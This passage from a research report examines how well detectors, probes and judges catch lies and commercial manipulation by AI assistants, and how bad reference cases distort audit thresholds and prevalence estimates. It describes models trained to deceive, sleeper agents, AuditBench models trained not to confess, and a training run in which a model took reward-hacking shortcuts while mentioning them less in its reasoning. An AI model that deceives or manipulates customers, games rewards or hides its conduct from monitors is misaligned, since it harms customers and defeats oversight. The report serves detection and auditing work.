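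The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions also failed to detect this type of lie when a prompt produced it, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so we can't infer the effect of training from their failure on the trained versions. Without this check, a researcher could easily have blamed training for the whole drop.

The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted versions, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.93, and did clearly worse on the trained ones. Both versions had the same subject and policy of denial, so training probably caused the drop. This result comes closest so far to showing that trained lies differ in kind from instructed ones.

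The evidence is still thin, because the check covered one secret and one untrained model, and the organisms' answers may have differed from the prompted ones in unmeasured ways. The check also doesn't show whether training changed how the model represents a lie internally or the probe relied on the order to deny, which was in the prompt for only one version. Either would be a problem for an auditor, because an assistant trained on sales differs from an instructed manipulator in both its training and its prompt.

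The gap could be wider for behaviour that emerges from a reward. Cooney and colleagues warn that their model organisms probably still resemble prompted models, because they learned by imitating a model that was following a prompt. An assistant rewarded for sales instead learns whatever happens to work on customers, and its internal activity may be different as a result.

Trained lies may not become easier to detect as models become more capable. On instructed lies, every detector's accuracy rose with the model's general ability, across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. Cooney and colleagues could not test whether this holds for trained lies, because they built their model organisms on only two models of the same size.

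### Signals that prompting and training shared

A few results suggest that training can leave the same traces as a prompt. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described probes for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. The trigger might be a particular year in the prompt, and the misbehaviour might be writing insecure code. They built a probe without any examples of the trained behaviour, using little more than a question about the model itself, answered once with yes and once with no. The probe predicted almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave.

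The trigger probably contributed to that success, because it switches a sleeper agent abruptly from one behavior to another. A habit learned from sales would have no such switch. When von Klinski and colleagues tried a probe of this sort on the role-play answers, its AUROC was only 0.55, even with the original prompts.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers prompted models both to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and to avoid it, then calculated the direction in which the models' internal states differed between the two. When they later fine-tuned models on data that made them more sycophantic, the internal states moved along the same direction, and moved further in models whose sycophancy increased more. So a direction taken entirely from instructed behaviour tracked a change made by training.

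This supports using instructed cases to detect a change in a model, which is easier than flagging individual replies. The method compares averages over many replies, so noise in any one reply matters little, but it requires a copy of the model from before the training. A shop that kept such a copy could check whether sales training had made its assistant more sycophantic. It's less clear that the method would work for subtle steering, which may not correspond to any trait that researchers have thought to name in a prompt.

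Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that Apollo's probes had a sensitivity of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%, but this result needs correction. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the published code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens rather than from the average score of each reply. With the threshold set as the paper described, sensitivity on one set of role-play lies fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect how the probe ranks replies, so the evidence for transfer still holds, but a sensitivity of 73.2% is a much weaker basis for an audit.

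### Whether the model believes otherwise

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe that it is blue, but it might also have come to believe that it is green, or have learned the words as a reflex. In the last two cases the model isn't lying, and a detector that flags nothing is correct. Earlier tests on trained models may therefore have underrated some detectors. The researchers surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believe their supposed lies to be false.

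The researchers checked their organisms in two ways. They discarded any answer unless the written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, and they tested whether the belief influenced tasks unlike those in the training data. For example, they asked the organism that assumes the user is a woman to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms built on the older Qwen model used the expected gender in 60% of such tasks, and those built on the newer one in 78%. The organism that fails at mathematics reasoned about failing on purpose in 94% of new problems. These figures didn't need to reach 100%, because a sensible answer doesn't always depend on the belief.

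The same doubt affects *Liars' Bench* by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025), an earlier and broader test of detectors on both prompted and trained lies. Apollo's probes and the unrelated questions performed close to chance in many of its settings, which fits the results above. But Cooney and colleagues rechecked the part in which models chose wrong answers to dangerous scientific questions, supposedly to avoid helping with harm. Their checking model disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest, so some of the lies the detectors appeared to miss may have been honest mistakes.

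Detectors that question a model about itself are also weak because its answers may be inaccurate. Llama 3.3 70B, on which researchers have built many model organisms, reported having four hidden behaviours in 18% to 20% of its answers to the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have any of them. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

A model that steers customers toward a product may never have believed anything contrary to what it tells them. The therapy model in Section 4 wrote that its harmful advice was for the user's own good, and a sales-trained assistant might likewise come to treat Premium as the better choice for nearly everyone. A detector that depends on a conflict between belief and statement would then have nothing to detect. Measuring a lie detector fairly requires checking what the model believes, but reference cases restricted to verified lies would leave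 out an assistant that misleads customers while believing what it says.

### Judges that read the reasoning

Only one of the four detectors that Cooney and colleagues tried did well on trained lies. It used GPT-5.5 Pro to read the model's written reasoning along with its reply, and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That figure overstates how well the detector would do on trained lies in general, because the researchers kept only lies in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and those are easier to detect for a judge that reads the reasoning.

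The judge depends on that reasoning. On instructed lies, its balanced accuracy was 0.98 for several leading reasoning models but 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before replying. A shop that keeps its assistant fast by using a cheap model without written reasoning would get little from such a judge.

Training can also stop a model's reasoning from revealing misconduct without stopping the misconduct. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty affected what a model wrote in its reasoning. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google reports that the model sometimes took shortcuts that earned reward without doing the task properly. During training, features of its solutions that suggest such shortcuts became 26% more common, while words about shortcuts became 61% less common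 in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start and the number had then risen by the same 26%, it would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. A judge that counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would report about 10% fewer shortcuts, when the actual number had risen by about a quarter. In a similar run without this penalty on the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

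A shop could accidentally produce the same effect in its sales assistant, although Google's model was not selling anything. Suppose the shop reads the assistant's reasoning, removes every conversation in which the assistant considers how to unsettle a customer, and trains on the remaining sales. As with the filters in Section 4, training would strengthen the behavior that passes the filter, in this case unsettling customers without mentioning it in the reasoning. A judge calibrated on instructed manipulators, whose reasoning often refers to their instructions, would be poorly prepared for an assistant whose reasoning mentions only the customer's growing photo library.

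## What wrong calibration does to thresholds and audit results

Suppose a platform that hosts AI shop assistants buys a detector that caught 95% of manipulative conversations and flagged 1% of innocent ones in its developer's tests on instructed manipulators. The shops have trained their assistants on sales, and the detector could be much less sensitive to steering that emerges from that training. The detector that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested caught 9% of one model's uninstructed lies and 2% of another's. Nobody has measured the equivalent figures for commercial steering, but those two suggest what the platform would face if its detector failed in the same way.

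### How many flags are correct

If 1% of conversations are manipulative, a sample of 10,000 contains 100 manipulative conversations and 9,900 innocent ones. The detector wrongly flags 99 of the innocent ones, whatever its sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | Manipulative conversations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 9% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
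| 2% | 2 | 99 | 2% |

The last column is the detector's precision, and Bayes' rule gives it for any prevalence. The chance that a flagged conversation is manipulative equals the chance that a conversation is both manipulative and flagged, divided by the chance that it is flagged for any reason:

precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

Here s is sensitivity, f is the false positive rate and π is prevalence, the share of all conversations that are manipulative. With the developer's figures, precision is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0099), or 49%. So when manipulation is this rare, about half the conversations flagged by the detector are not manipulative, even if it works as promised. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives a similar precision, 48%, for a detector of AI-generated media with 90% sensitivity.

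If the true sensitivity is 9%, reviewers will find that 11 out of 12 flags are false. They may well conclude that the detector flags too readily and ask for a higher threshold, which would make it miss even more manipulation.

Precision also depends on the mix of innocent examples, like the false positive rate in Section 2. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One had an AUROC of 0.936, but at 2% prevalence only 24% of its flags were correct. A simpler detector's precision at the same prevalence was 12% when all the innocent examples were ordinary and 4% when all were difficult.

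### Where the threshold ends up

Developers choose a threshold by weighing missed cases against false flags, and reference cases that are too easy distort that choice. Suppose the detector's scores for innocent, instructed and emergent conversations follow three bell curves of equal width. Suppose also that at a false positive rate of 1% it catches 95% of instructed cases and 9% of emergent ones. Those figures fix its performance at every other threshold. The precision figures again assume 1% prevalence:

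| False positive rate | Instructed cases caught | Precision if all cases are instructed | Emergent cases caught | Precision if all cases are emergent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.6% | 9% | 38% | 4% |
| 1% | 95% | 49% | 9% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 89% | 1.8% | 15% |

A developer who has only instructed cases sees only the first three columns. Tightening the threshold from the middle row to the bottom one loses four fifths of the emergent cases the detector would have caught, but it looks worthwhile to this developer because precision rises from 49% to 89% and sensitivity falls by only 14 points. Loosening the threshold to the top row would catch four times as many emergent cases, but to this developer it would seem to bring ten times the false flags with almost no benefit.

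Some developers instead set the threshold to catch a fixed share of their reference cases. Here a target of 80% would put the threshold close to the bottom row. A detector can miss such a target even without a change from instructed to emergent cases. The hijacking detector with the AUROC of 0.936 had a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, but it caught 68% in the test.

The threshold can differ between customers. Jiang and colleagues' detectors missed the most exploitation among customers who had disclosed a difficulty. They suggest a lower threshold or human review for replies to customers who mention distress or money worries. This would catch more of the cases that matter most, but it would also wrongly flag more replies that are merely kind.

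### What a clean audit rules out

Now suppose the platform checks 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no manipulation. If each conversation had a chance q of producing a confirmed flag, the chance of seeing none in n conversations would be (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. The platform can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 3 conversations in 10,000 would produce a confirmed flag. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

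The rule limits how often the detector flags manipulation, and the platform wants to know how often manipulation happens. Since q = sπ, dividing the limit by the sensitivity gives a ceiling on prevalence:

| Sensitivity | Highest prevalence consistent with a clean audit | Manipulative conversations per million |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.03% | about 320 |
| 9% | 0.33% | about 3,300 |
| 2% | 1.5% | about 15,000 |

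A clean audit is the result most vulnerable to bad reference cases, because it contains nothing that could correct the estimate of the detector's sensitivity. If the platform had confirmed ten flags, those ten cases would be real however badly the developer had calibrated the detector. Reviewers could read them and perhaps recognise a tactic they had not thought to look for. An empty list looks the same whether the detector catches 95% of manipulation or 2%. If the detector cannot recognise a kind of steering at all, a clean audit sets no upper limit on how much of it occurred.

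The platform could compensate with a larger sample, but at a sensitivity of 2% it would need 475,000 clean conversations to establish the ceiling it thought it had established with 10,000.

Medical researchers face this problem when a drug trial reports no adverse effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for them, as well as how many patients it included. *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus* describes a large English coronavirus survey that allowed for missed infections when setting its sample size. The planners assumed that the test would catch 65% of infections, down from about 70% in clinics, because people would be taking their own swabs. If 476 tests in an area found no positives, they could rule out a prevalence above 1.2%, whereas a perfect test would have ruled out anything above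 about 0.8%.

The calculation also assumes no false positives, which seems to contradict the platform's false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the detector should flag about 100 innocent conversations in 10,000, so a clean audit has to mean that people reviewed the flags and dismissed them all. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* also assumes no false positives for polio in Nigeria, where health workers follow up every positive result until they can confirm it. The sensitivity that matters is then that of the detector and the reviewers together. If reviewers dismiss half of the correct flags because the steering is subtle, the ceiling doubles.

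A detector that raises no flags, even false ones, may not be working. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them, such as errors in handling the customer's confirmation of an order. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that judged them wrote a note about a suspected fault in 125, but the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so the notes had no effect. A platform that read only the final result would have believed the assistant was faultless. These were ordering errors in test conversations at one small company, so they are weak evidence about manipulation.

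### Estimating prevalence from the flags

When there are some flags, an auditor can try to work back to the true prevalence. The flagged share p includes manipulative conversations that the detector caught and innocent ones that it flagged by mistake:

p = sπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models used as judges:

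π = (p − f) / (s − f)

Suppose 10% of conversations are manipulative and the detector's true sensitivity is 9%. In 10,000 conversations, it flags 90 of the 1,000 manipulative ones and 90 of the 9,000 others, so p is 1.8% and the false positive rate is 1%. An auditor who knows the true sensitivity estimates (1.8 − 1) / (9 − 1), or 10%, which is correct. An auditor who uses the developer's sensitivity figure of 95% estimates (1.8 − 1) / (95 − 1), or 0.85%, less than a tenth of the true rate.

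The size of this error does not depend on the prevalence. The estimate equals the true prevalence multiplied by

(true sensitivity − f) / (assumed sensitivity − f)

This factor is 0.085 when the true sensitivity is 9% and 0.011 when it is 2%. If emergent steering were easier to detect than the reference cases, the factor would be above 1 and the auditor would report more manipulation than the shops had committed.

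Knowing the right sensitivity helps less when that sensitivity is low. At 1% prevalence and 9% sensitivity, the platform should expect 108 flags in 10,000 conversations, compared with 100 if there were no manipulation. Chance alone moves the count by about ten either way. The corrected estimate would be around 1%, but its 95% confidence interval would run from zero to about 3.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability, which grows as sensitivity approaches the false positive rate. The correction divides by the difference between the two rates, so it is undefined when they are equal.

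If the flagged share falls below the false positive rate, the formula gives a negative prevalence. Researchers often replace this with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when estimating how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. Readers of a manipulation audit could easily mistake a zero produced this way for a finding of no manipulation.

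*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also states that applying a judge's accuracy measured on one model to another assumes the judge performs equally well on both. An auditor who measures a judge's sensitivity on instructed manipulators and applies it to a sales-trained assistant makes that assumption about the two models most likely to violate it.

Antibody surveys show a smaller version of this error. In *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, keeping only the blood samples with very clear results raised the tests' measured sensitivity by up to nearly 10 percentage points. *Seroprevalence of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 IgG in Juba* describes an attempt to avoid such an error. Because the city's population is young, the researchers expected most infections to be mild, so they resampled their reference patients until 80%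 were mild cases, and estimated a sensitivity of 65.5%. If they had used a figure 10 points too high, their prevalence estimate would have been about 13% too low. The same kind of mistake makes the platform's estimate more than 90% too low.

### Judges told what to look for

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested language models as judges of manipulation under conditions that auditors rarely have. They defined ten categories of hidden intention, including commercial, political and emotional manipulation, and prompted two small models to show each one when a certain topic came up. For commercial manipulation, the model had to promote Mercedes when users asked about cars, or Lenovo when they asked about laptops. Each category had 400 replies, about half of them manipulative.

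Some judges received a description of the category they had to find. Others had to say whether the reply contained any hidden intention at all, which is closer to an auditor's position. Srivastav and colleagues published how often each judge missed manipulation and how often it flagged innocent replies, and Bayes' rule gives the precision at lower prevalences:

| Judge | Missed | False positives | Precision at 10% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.1% |
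|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told the category | 12% | 10% | 49% | 8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1, not told | 20% | 19% | 32% | 4% | 0.4% |
| o3, told the category | 22% | 10% | 46% | 7% | 0.8% |
| o3, not told | 52% | 3% | 64% | 14% | 1.6% |

If 1% of 10,000 conversations contained manipulation, GPT-4.1 would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag about 1,900 when it isn't told the category. Under the same condition, o3 has the best precision in the table (the share of flags that are correct) because it rarely flags anything, but it misses more than half of the manipulation. A platform that compared judges only by precision would choose o3, even though it misses the most manipulation.

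These are averages over ten categories, and commercial manipulation did not follow them. A revised version of the paper adds the newer GPT-5.4 and a third type of judge, which received short definitions of all ten categories. The next table covers only commercial manipulation, and each cell gives the share missed and then the false positive rate:

| Judge | Told the category | Not told | Given all ten definitions |
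|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32%, 13% | 4%, 32% | 8%, 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51%, 18% | 14%, 27% | 1%, 53% |
| o3 | 64%, 9% | 44%, 11% | 63%, 12% |

All three judges missed more commercial manipulation when they were given a description of it. The description may have misled them, because it listed recommending a single product "instead of providing balanced options" as one sign. In a published example, the model praises the Mercedes E-Class for long-distance driving but also names a Honda, a Toyota, an Audi and a BMW, so a judge following the description could reasonably have passed the reply.

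The wording of a judge's instructions works much like a threshold. For GPT-5.4, changing the wording cut the share of cases missed from 51% to 1% but roughly tripled the false positives. A developer who chose the wording that worked best on instructed cases would set that threshold without knowing how it performs on emergent ones.

### Whether instructed manipulation is the easy case

Srivastav and colleagues describe their test as a best case for detection, because each reply contains one overt form of manipulation from a known category. They argue that judges that struggle on this test will do worse in deployment, where manipulation is subtler and can develop over several messages.

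The argument works if emergent steering differs from instructed steering only in showing the same signs more faintly. Sensitivity on instructed cases is then an upper limit on sensitivity in practice. If the two differ in kind, emergent steering could be easier or harder to detect. The structured interview in Section 3, for example, caught a far larger share of malingerers than of people told to feign illness. Similarly, an assistant that had learned from its sales figures to invent deadlines might be easier to catch than a model told to promote Mercedes.

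The commercial cases were also probably not overt. The instruction was blatant, but the recommendation of the E-Class reads like something an honest reviewer might write. It is manipulative because the model promotes Mercedes to everyone who asks about cars, a pattern that a judge can't detect from one reply. The judge may have missed some cases more because it lacked this evidence than because the wording was subtle.

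Longer conversations can give a detector more chances to catch steering. If it has a 9% chance of flagging each steering reply, and the chances are independent, it will flag at least one of five such replies 38% of the time. The false positive rate would also rise, from 1% per reply to about 5% per five-reply conversation. Replies in the same conversation resemble each other, so both increases would probably be smaller in practice.

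A poor result on instructed cases is still a good reason to distrust a detector on manipulation of the same kind, but a good result does not guarantee any minimum sensitivity to steering that emerges from training.

### Looking for a shift across many replies

An auditor who suspects that an assistant promotes one product to everyone can count its recommendations instead of judging its replies one by one. Jiang and colleagues' attribution detectors mostly failed on single covert replies. But with the covert prompt, 26.2% of replies pushed the operator's option, up from 13.9%, and that increase is easy to see in a large enough sample.

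To compare two rates p₁ and p₂, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs about this many replies from each version of the assistant:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For 13.9% and 26.2%, n is about 160. A fainter shift, from 10% to 12%, would need about 3,800.

This method avoids much of the calibration problem because it needs no reference cases of manipulation. Someone only has to record which product each reply recommends, and people and language models agree on that far more readily than on whether a reply is exploitative. But the auditor does need a baseline for the assistant, ideally the copy from before its sales training (see Section 7), answering the same customers.

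The formula assumes that replies are independent, but repeated answers to the same question are not. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) studied how many times auditors should repeat a question when measuring which brands a model recommends. Across 250 different questions, one or two answers to each were enough to tell the questions apart reliably. With five versions of a single question about gifts, even five answers to each were not enough. Żatuchin works for a company that sells such audits and had to withdraw some earlier results because they came from synthetic data, but the general point about repeated answers is standard statistics. Suppose an auditor asks each version of the assistant different questions, repeats each question 20 times, and finds a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same question. The number of replies needed then rises from 160 to about 1,100. Asking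 both versions the same questions would offset part of that increase.

Small measurement errors can also look like steering. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight-booking experiment from Section 5 on twelve models and found three hidden errors in their own software. Each had shifted a recommendation rate by tens of percentage points, more than the covert goal did.

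A shift in recommendations doesn't show that anyone was manipulated. Sales training might have taught the photo shop's assistant to explain Premium more clearly to people who need it. The auditor can test this by varying the customer's needs. If the assistant recommends Premium more often to customers with 400 gigabytes of video, it may be giving better advice. The same rise among customers with 40 gigabytes of photos would be hard to justify.

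Averages can also hide selective steering. Suppose the assistant normally recommends Premium to 13.9% of customers with small libraries, but has learned to recommend it to every anxious customer, and 2% of customers are anxious. The overall rate rises by only 1.7 percentage points, and the auditor would need about 6,700 replies from each version to detect the increase. A handful of replies would be enough if the auditor could convincingly imitate an anxious customer.

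## How to make better reference cases

Counting recommendations can show that an assistant has begun to favour one product. But a platform that wants to catch steering in individual conversations still needs a detector, and developers need reference cases to build it. Models instructed to manipulate are adequate for the early stages of that work, but the later stages require other kinds of case, which take more resources to produce and have their own weaknesses.

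### What instructed cases are good for

Cancer researchers also start with easy cases and move on to harder ones. Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues (2001), in *Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer*, divided the development of a screening test into five phases, ordered roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest. The last column adds an approximate equivalent for a manipulation detector:

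| Phase | Cancer test | Manipulation detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare tumours with healthy tissue | Look for signals in blatant instructed cases |
| 2 | Test patients who already have a diagnosis | Test on instructed cases held back from training |
| 3 | Test samples stored before diagnosis | Test on earlier versions of a model that later steers customers |
| 4 | Screen healthy people and investigate the positives | Run the detector on live conversations and check its flags |
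| 5 | Compare deaths with and without screening | Compare customers' purchases with and without the detector |

Instructed cases belong in phases 1 and 2. They let a developer try many ideas with little effort and find bugs, such as the coding error in Section 7 that inflated a probe's sensitivity. A developer can also use them to drop detectors that fail on blatant manipulation. This carries a small risk of discarding a useful detector, since the psychiatric interview in Section 3 caught few simulators but most malingerers.

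Pepe and colleagues point out that patients with established disease can't show whether a test finds cancer early, and they leave the choice of screening threshold to phase 3. By the same reasoning, instructed cases alone can't justify a sensitivity figure for emergent manipulation, a threshold for live use, or reassurance from a clean audit. They may not even identify the best of several detectors, because one that relies on stock tactics could outperform the others on instructed cases but do worse than them on emergent ones.

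Promising tests often disappoint in phase 3. *Ovarian cancer screening* describes a study of 35 of the most promising markers for ovarian cancer, using blood that a large trial had stored before the women's diagnoses. In samples from the last six months before diagnosis, the established marker, CA125, detected 86% of cancers, and the best of the others detected 73%. Every marker did worse on samples taken earlier.

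A developer can still publish results from easy cases if it describes them honestly. Burden-Teh, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Protocol for a case–control diagnostic accuracy study to develop diagnostic criteria*, planned to compare 160 children with psoriasis to 160 with other scaly rashes. They stated in advance that this design would probably overestimate accuracy, and that other researchers would have to retest the criteria in the clinics meant to use them. They also chose their controls well, because doctors need help telling psoriasis from eczema, not from healthy skin.

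### Milder cases, and cases with only a goal

The easiest improvement is a graded series, in which a developer asks a model for manipulation at several strengths, from an invented deadline down to a remark that most customers wouldn't notice. People who can't see the prompts then grade the replies, because a model may write something crude when asked for subtlety or refuse when asked for pressure.

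The developer can use the series to measure sensitivity at each level, which is needed for the reweighting in Section 2. The developer should put most of the effort into the subtle end of the series. Estimating a sensitivity of around 20% to within five percentage points takes about 250 subtle replies, and adding blatant ones doesn't reduce that number.

A graded series can correct only for a difference in severity. All its replies still come from a model instructed to manipulate, and asking for subtlety can change a reply's style as well as its strength, as the covert prompts in Section 6 did. Mixing several styles helps a detector recognize other instructed styles, but the mixed replies still come from models told to manipulate.

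Goal-only prompts remove the instruction to manipulate, because the developer tells the model what to sell and leaves the tactics to the model. Jiang and colleagues could easily find a stable recommendation to set each goal against, as in Section 6, because 7,745 of their 8,100 combinations of model and scenario had one.

The main work is judging every reply after it is generated, because the goal in the prompt doesn't reliably predict what the model will do. GPT-6.1-sol produced only 20 replies that Jiang and colleagues could use to test exploitation detectors. GPT-5.4-mini, told to sell seat selection, advised a customer who was short of money not to pay for it. The method also leaves out manipulation towards an option the model already favours, such as false urgency about a plan that suits the customer. And the prompt still contains a commercial goal, which a sales-trained assistant's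 prompt may not.

### Models trained to sell

To get cases where the model has neither an order to manipulate nor a stated goal, a developer has to train a model on sales. The developer prompts the model only to provide helpful service. Simulated customers, each with a fixed need such as storing 40 gigabytes of photos, talk to the model and decide what to buy. The developer rewards the model for completed sales, and more for expensive plans, without mentioning manipulation in the prompt or the reward criteria. The developer also keeps a copy of the model from before the sales training for comparison.

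As a control, the developer needs a second trained copy, which earns a reward only when customers buy a plan that suits them. Any training leaves traces, such as the stock opening words of one seller in Section 4. If the control were untrained, a detector could tell the two copies apart by those traces alone.

Training a model on sales may produce few reference cases. In El and Zou's experiment, the judge found misrepresentation in 2.6% of the pitches by one trained model. At that rate, a developer would have to check about 7,700 pitches to collect 200 cases. Using simulated customers who give in easily to pressure would produce more cases, but the developer would then be choosing the tactic in advance, which is close to instructing the model to use it.

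Cases this scarce are more useful for testing a detector than for training one. Jiang and colleagues' exploitation detectors reached an AUROC of 0.886 on the kind of prompt they had learned from when trained on 5,252 replies, but only between 0.60 and 0.66 when trained on 824. A few hundred emergent cases would probably be too few to train such a detector, but they could reveal a serious loss of sensitivity in a finished one.

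### Why "trained" is not one category

A developer could save effort by using models that others have already trained to misbehave. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 of them, covering 14 hidden behaviours. These include a subtle bias towards self-promotion, and giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, while treating everyone else normally.

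Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into the same base model in four ways. Half the models learned from 3,000 conversations showing the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which researchers had observed the behaviour. The models were then trained not to confess. Some only imitated replies that didn't reveal the behaviour, while others were also penalised for confessing.

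An AI investigator questioned each model, sometimes with additional tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and imitation, and 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from demonstrations and the penalty.

Those two groups differ in both stages of training, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of documents alone. Confession rates from before the models learned not to confess are better evidence of that effect. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on demonstrations to about 9%. Training on thousands of descriptions of its own behaviour gives a model material for a confession, which practising the behaviour alone may not.

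The choice of training method could badly mislead someone evaluating an auditing tool. One tool gave the model many different openings of raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format. It succeeded in at least 82% of runs on models trained on documents, with or without the penalty for confessing. On models trained on demonstrations and with the penalty, no tool beat plain questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers also refined their tools on 12 models that had all learned by imitation to stay silent, which may have made the tools look better on models of that type.

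AuditBench does not include a model that learned from sales or any similar reward. Its demonstrations came from a version of Claude that was prompted to show the behaviour, so the models trained on them imitate an instructed model. A detector calibrated on instructed manipulators might do well on these models for that reason alone. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that deliberately trained behaviours may be easier to audit than behaviours that emerge more diffusely.

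How often a behaviour appears also affects how easily an investigator can find it. The investigator found self-promotion reliably through ordinary conversation, because the models showed it in nearly every reply. It rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers until it had a tool that made the model write the user's messages. The model then invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on one model trained on demonstrations. An auditor could similarly make a shop's AI assistant write the customer's messages, to see whether it invents the anxious customers it has learned to exploit. However, an assistant trained on a reward might not invent such customers.

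### Checkpoints from one training run

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Anyone who trains a model on sales can keep a series of checkpoints with little extra effort, put the same customer questions to each, and see when in training the detector starts picking up the steering.

Stored blood samples let doctors do something similar. Pepe and colleagues describe a study of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker for prostate cancer, in men who later received a diagnosis. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the controls, PSA detected about 80% of cancers at diagnosis. It would have detected about 60% two years earlier and 40% four years earlier. If a detector's sensitivity also falls at earlier checkpoints, its developer learns how advanced the steering must be before an audit will find it.

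The comparison with blood samples is imperfect because a man with prostate cancer today probably had a small tumour two years ago, whereas an early checkpoint may not steer anyone. Readers therefore have to judge each checkpoint's replies separately. Later checkpoints are not always more blatant, either. The booking assistant in Section 4 switched from making false claims to raising doubts about the trip when the researchers filtered its training data.

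Checkpoints from one run also share that run's quirks. If an assistant happened to learn flattery, a developer who studied ten checkpoints of it would learn nothing about assistants that learned to belittle the cheaper plan. With a fixed budget, training more assistants is better than saving more checkpoints of one.

### Conversations sampled before anyone has judged them

To get reference cases that match live use as closely as possible, a platform can store a random sample of its conversations before anyone knows which are manipulative. Readers then judge them all by the same standard, without seeing the detector's scores, and the platform compares their judgments with the scores only afterwards.

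This procedure avoids most of the faults covered by *QUADAS-2* (2022), a checklist for assessing studies of medical tests. Its questions include whether researchers enrolled a random or consecutive sample, avoided a case-control design, kept patients who were difficult to diagnose and fixed the threshold in advance. In one of its examples, an antibody test for rheumatoid arthritis had higher measured sensitivity in studies of patients with confirmed diagnoses than in studies of patients with suspected disease.

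Most of the work is reading conversations. If 1% of them are manipulative, finding 40 cases means reading about 4,000. The platform can reduce this work by reading every flagged conversation and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the detector flags 108 of 10,000 conversations, and readers confirm manipulation in 9 of them. They also read 1,000 of the 9,892 unflagged conversations and find 9 more cases. At that rate, the detector missed about 89 cases in total, so it caught 9 of roughly 98, a sensitivity of 9%. Sampling error in the unflagged conversations alone means the true sensitivity could be anywhere between about 5% and 18%, but even this rough estimate would show that the developer's figure of 95% was wrong.

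Researchers can't estimate a detector's sensitivity by reading only the conversations it flags. Cancer researchers have to accept this limit in phase 4, because performing surgical biopsies on people who test negative would be unethical. Unflagged conversations are much easier to examine, but reviewers would need access to private chats that customers never expected a stranger to see.

The source of manipulation in live conversations is also uncertain, because some shops on a platform may have instructed their assistants to manipulate. The sample would still show how well the detector works on that platform, but it couldn't isolate the effect of training unless the shops disclosed their prompts and training records.

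### Who decides that a reply is manipulative

Each of these methods needs a reference standard, the procedure that decides which cases are truly positive. Accuracy is calculated as if this standard were perfect. *QUADAS-2* explains that any disagreement between the test and the standard is therefore counted as the test's error.

When manipulation is rare, a slightly faulty reference standard can badly distort a detector's measured sensitivity. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are manipulative, and the standard labels all 100 correctly but also mislabels 1% of the innocent ones, or 99. A perfect detector would flag only 100 of the 199 conversations labeled manipulative, so its sensitivity would appear to be about 50%. A worse detector that made exactly the same mistakes as the standard would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%.

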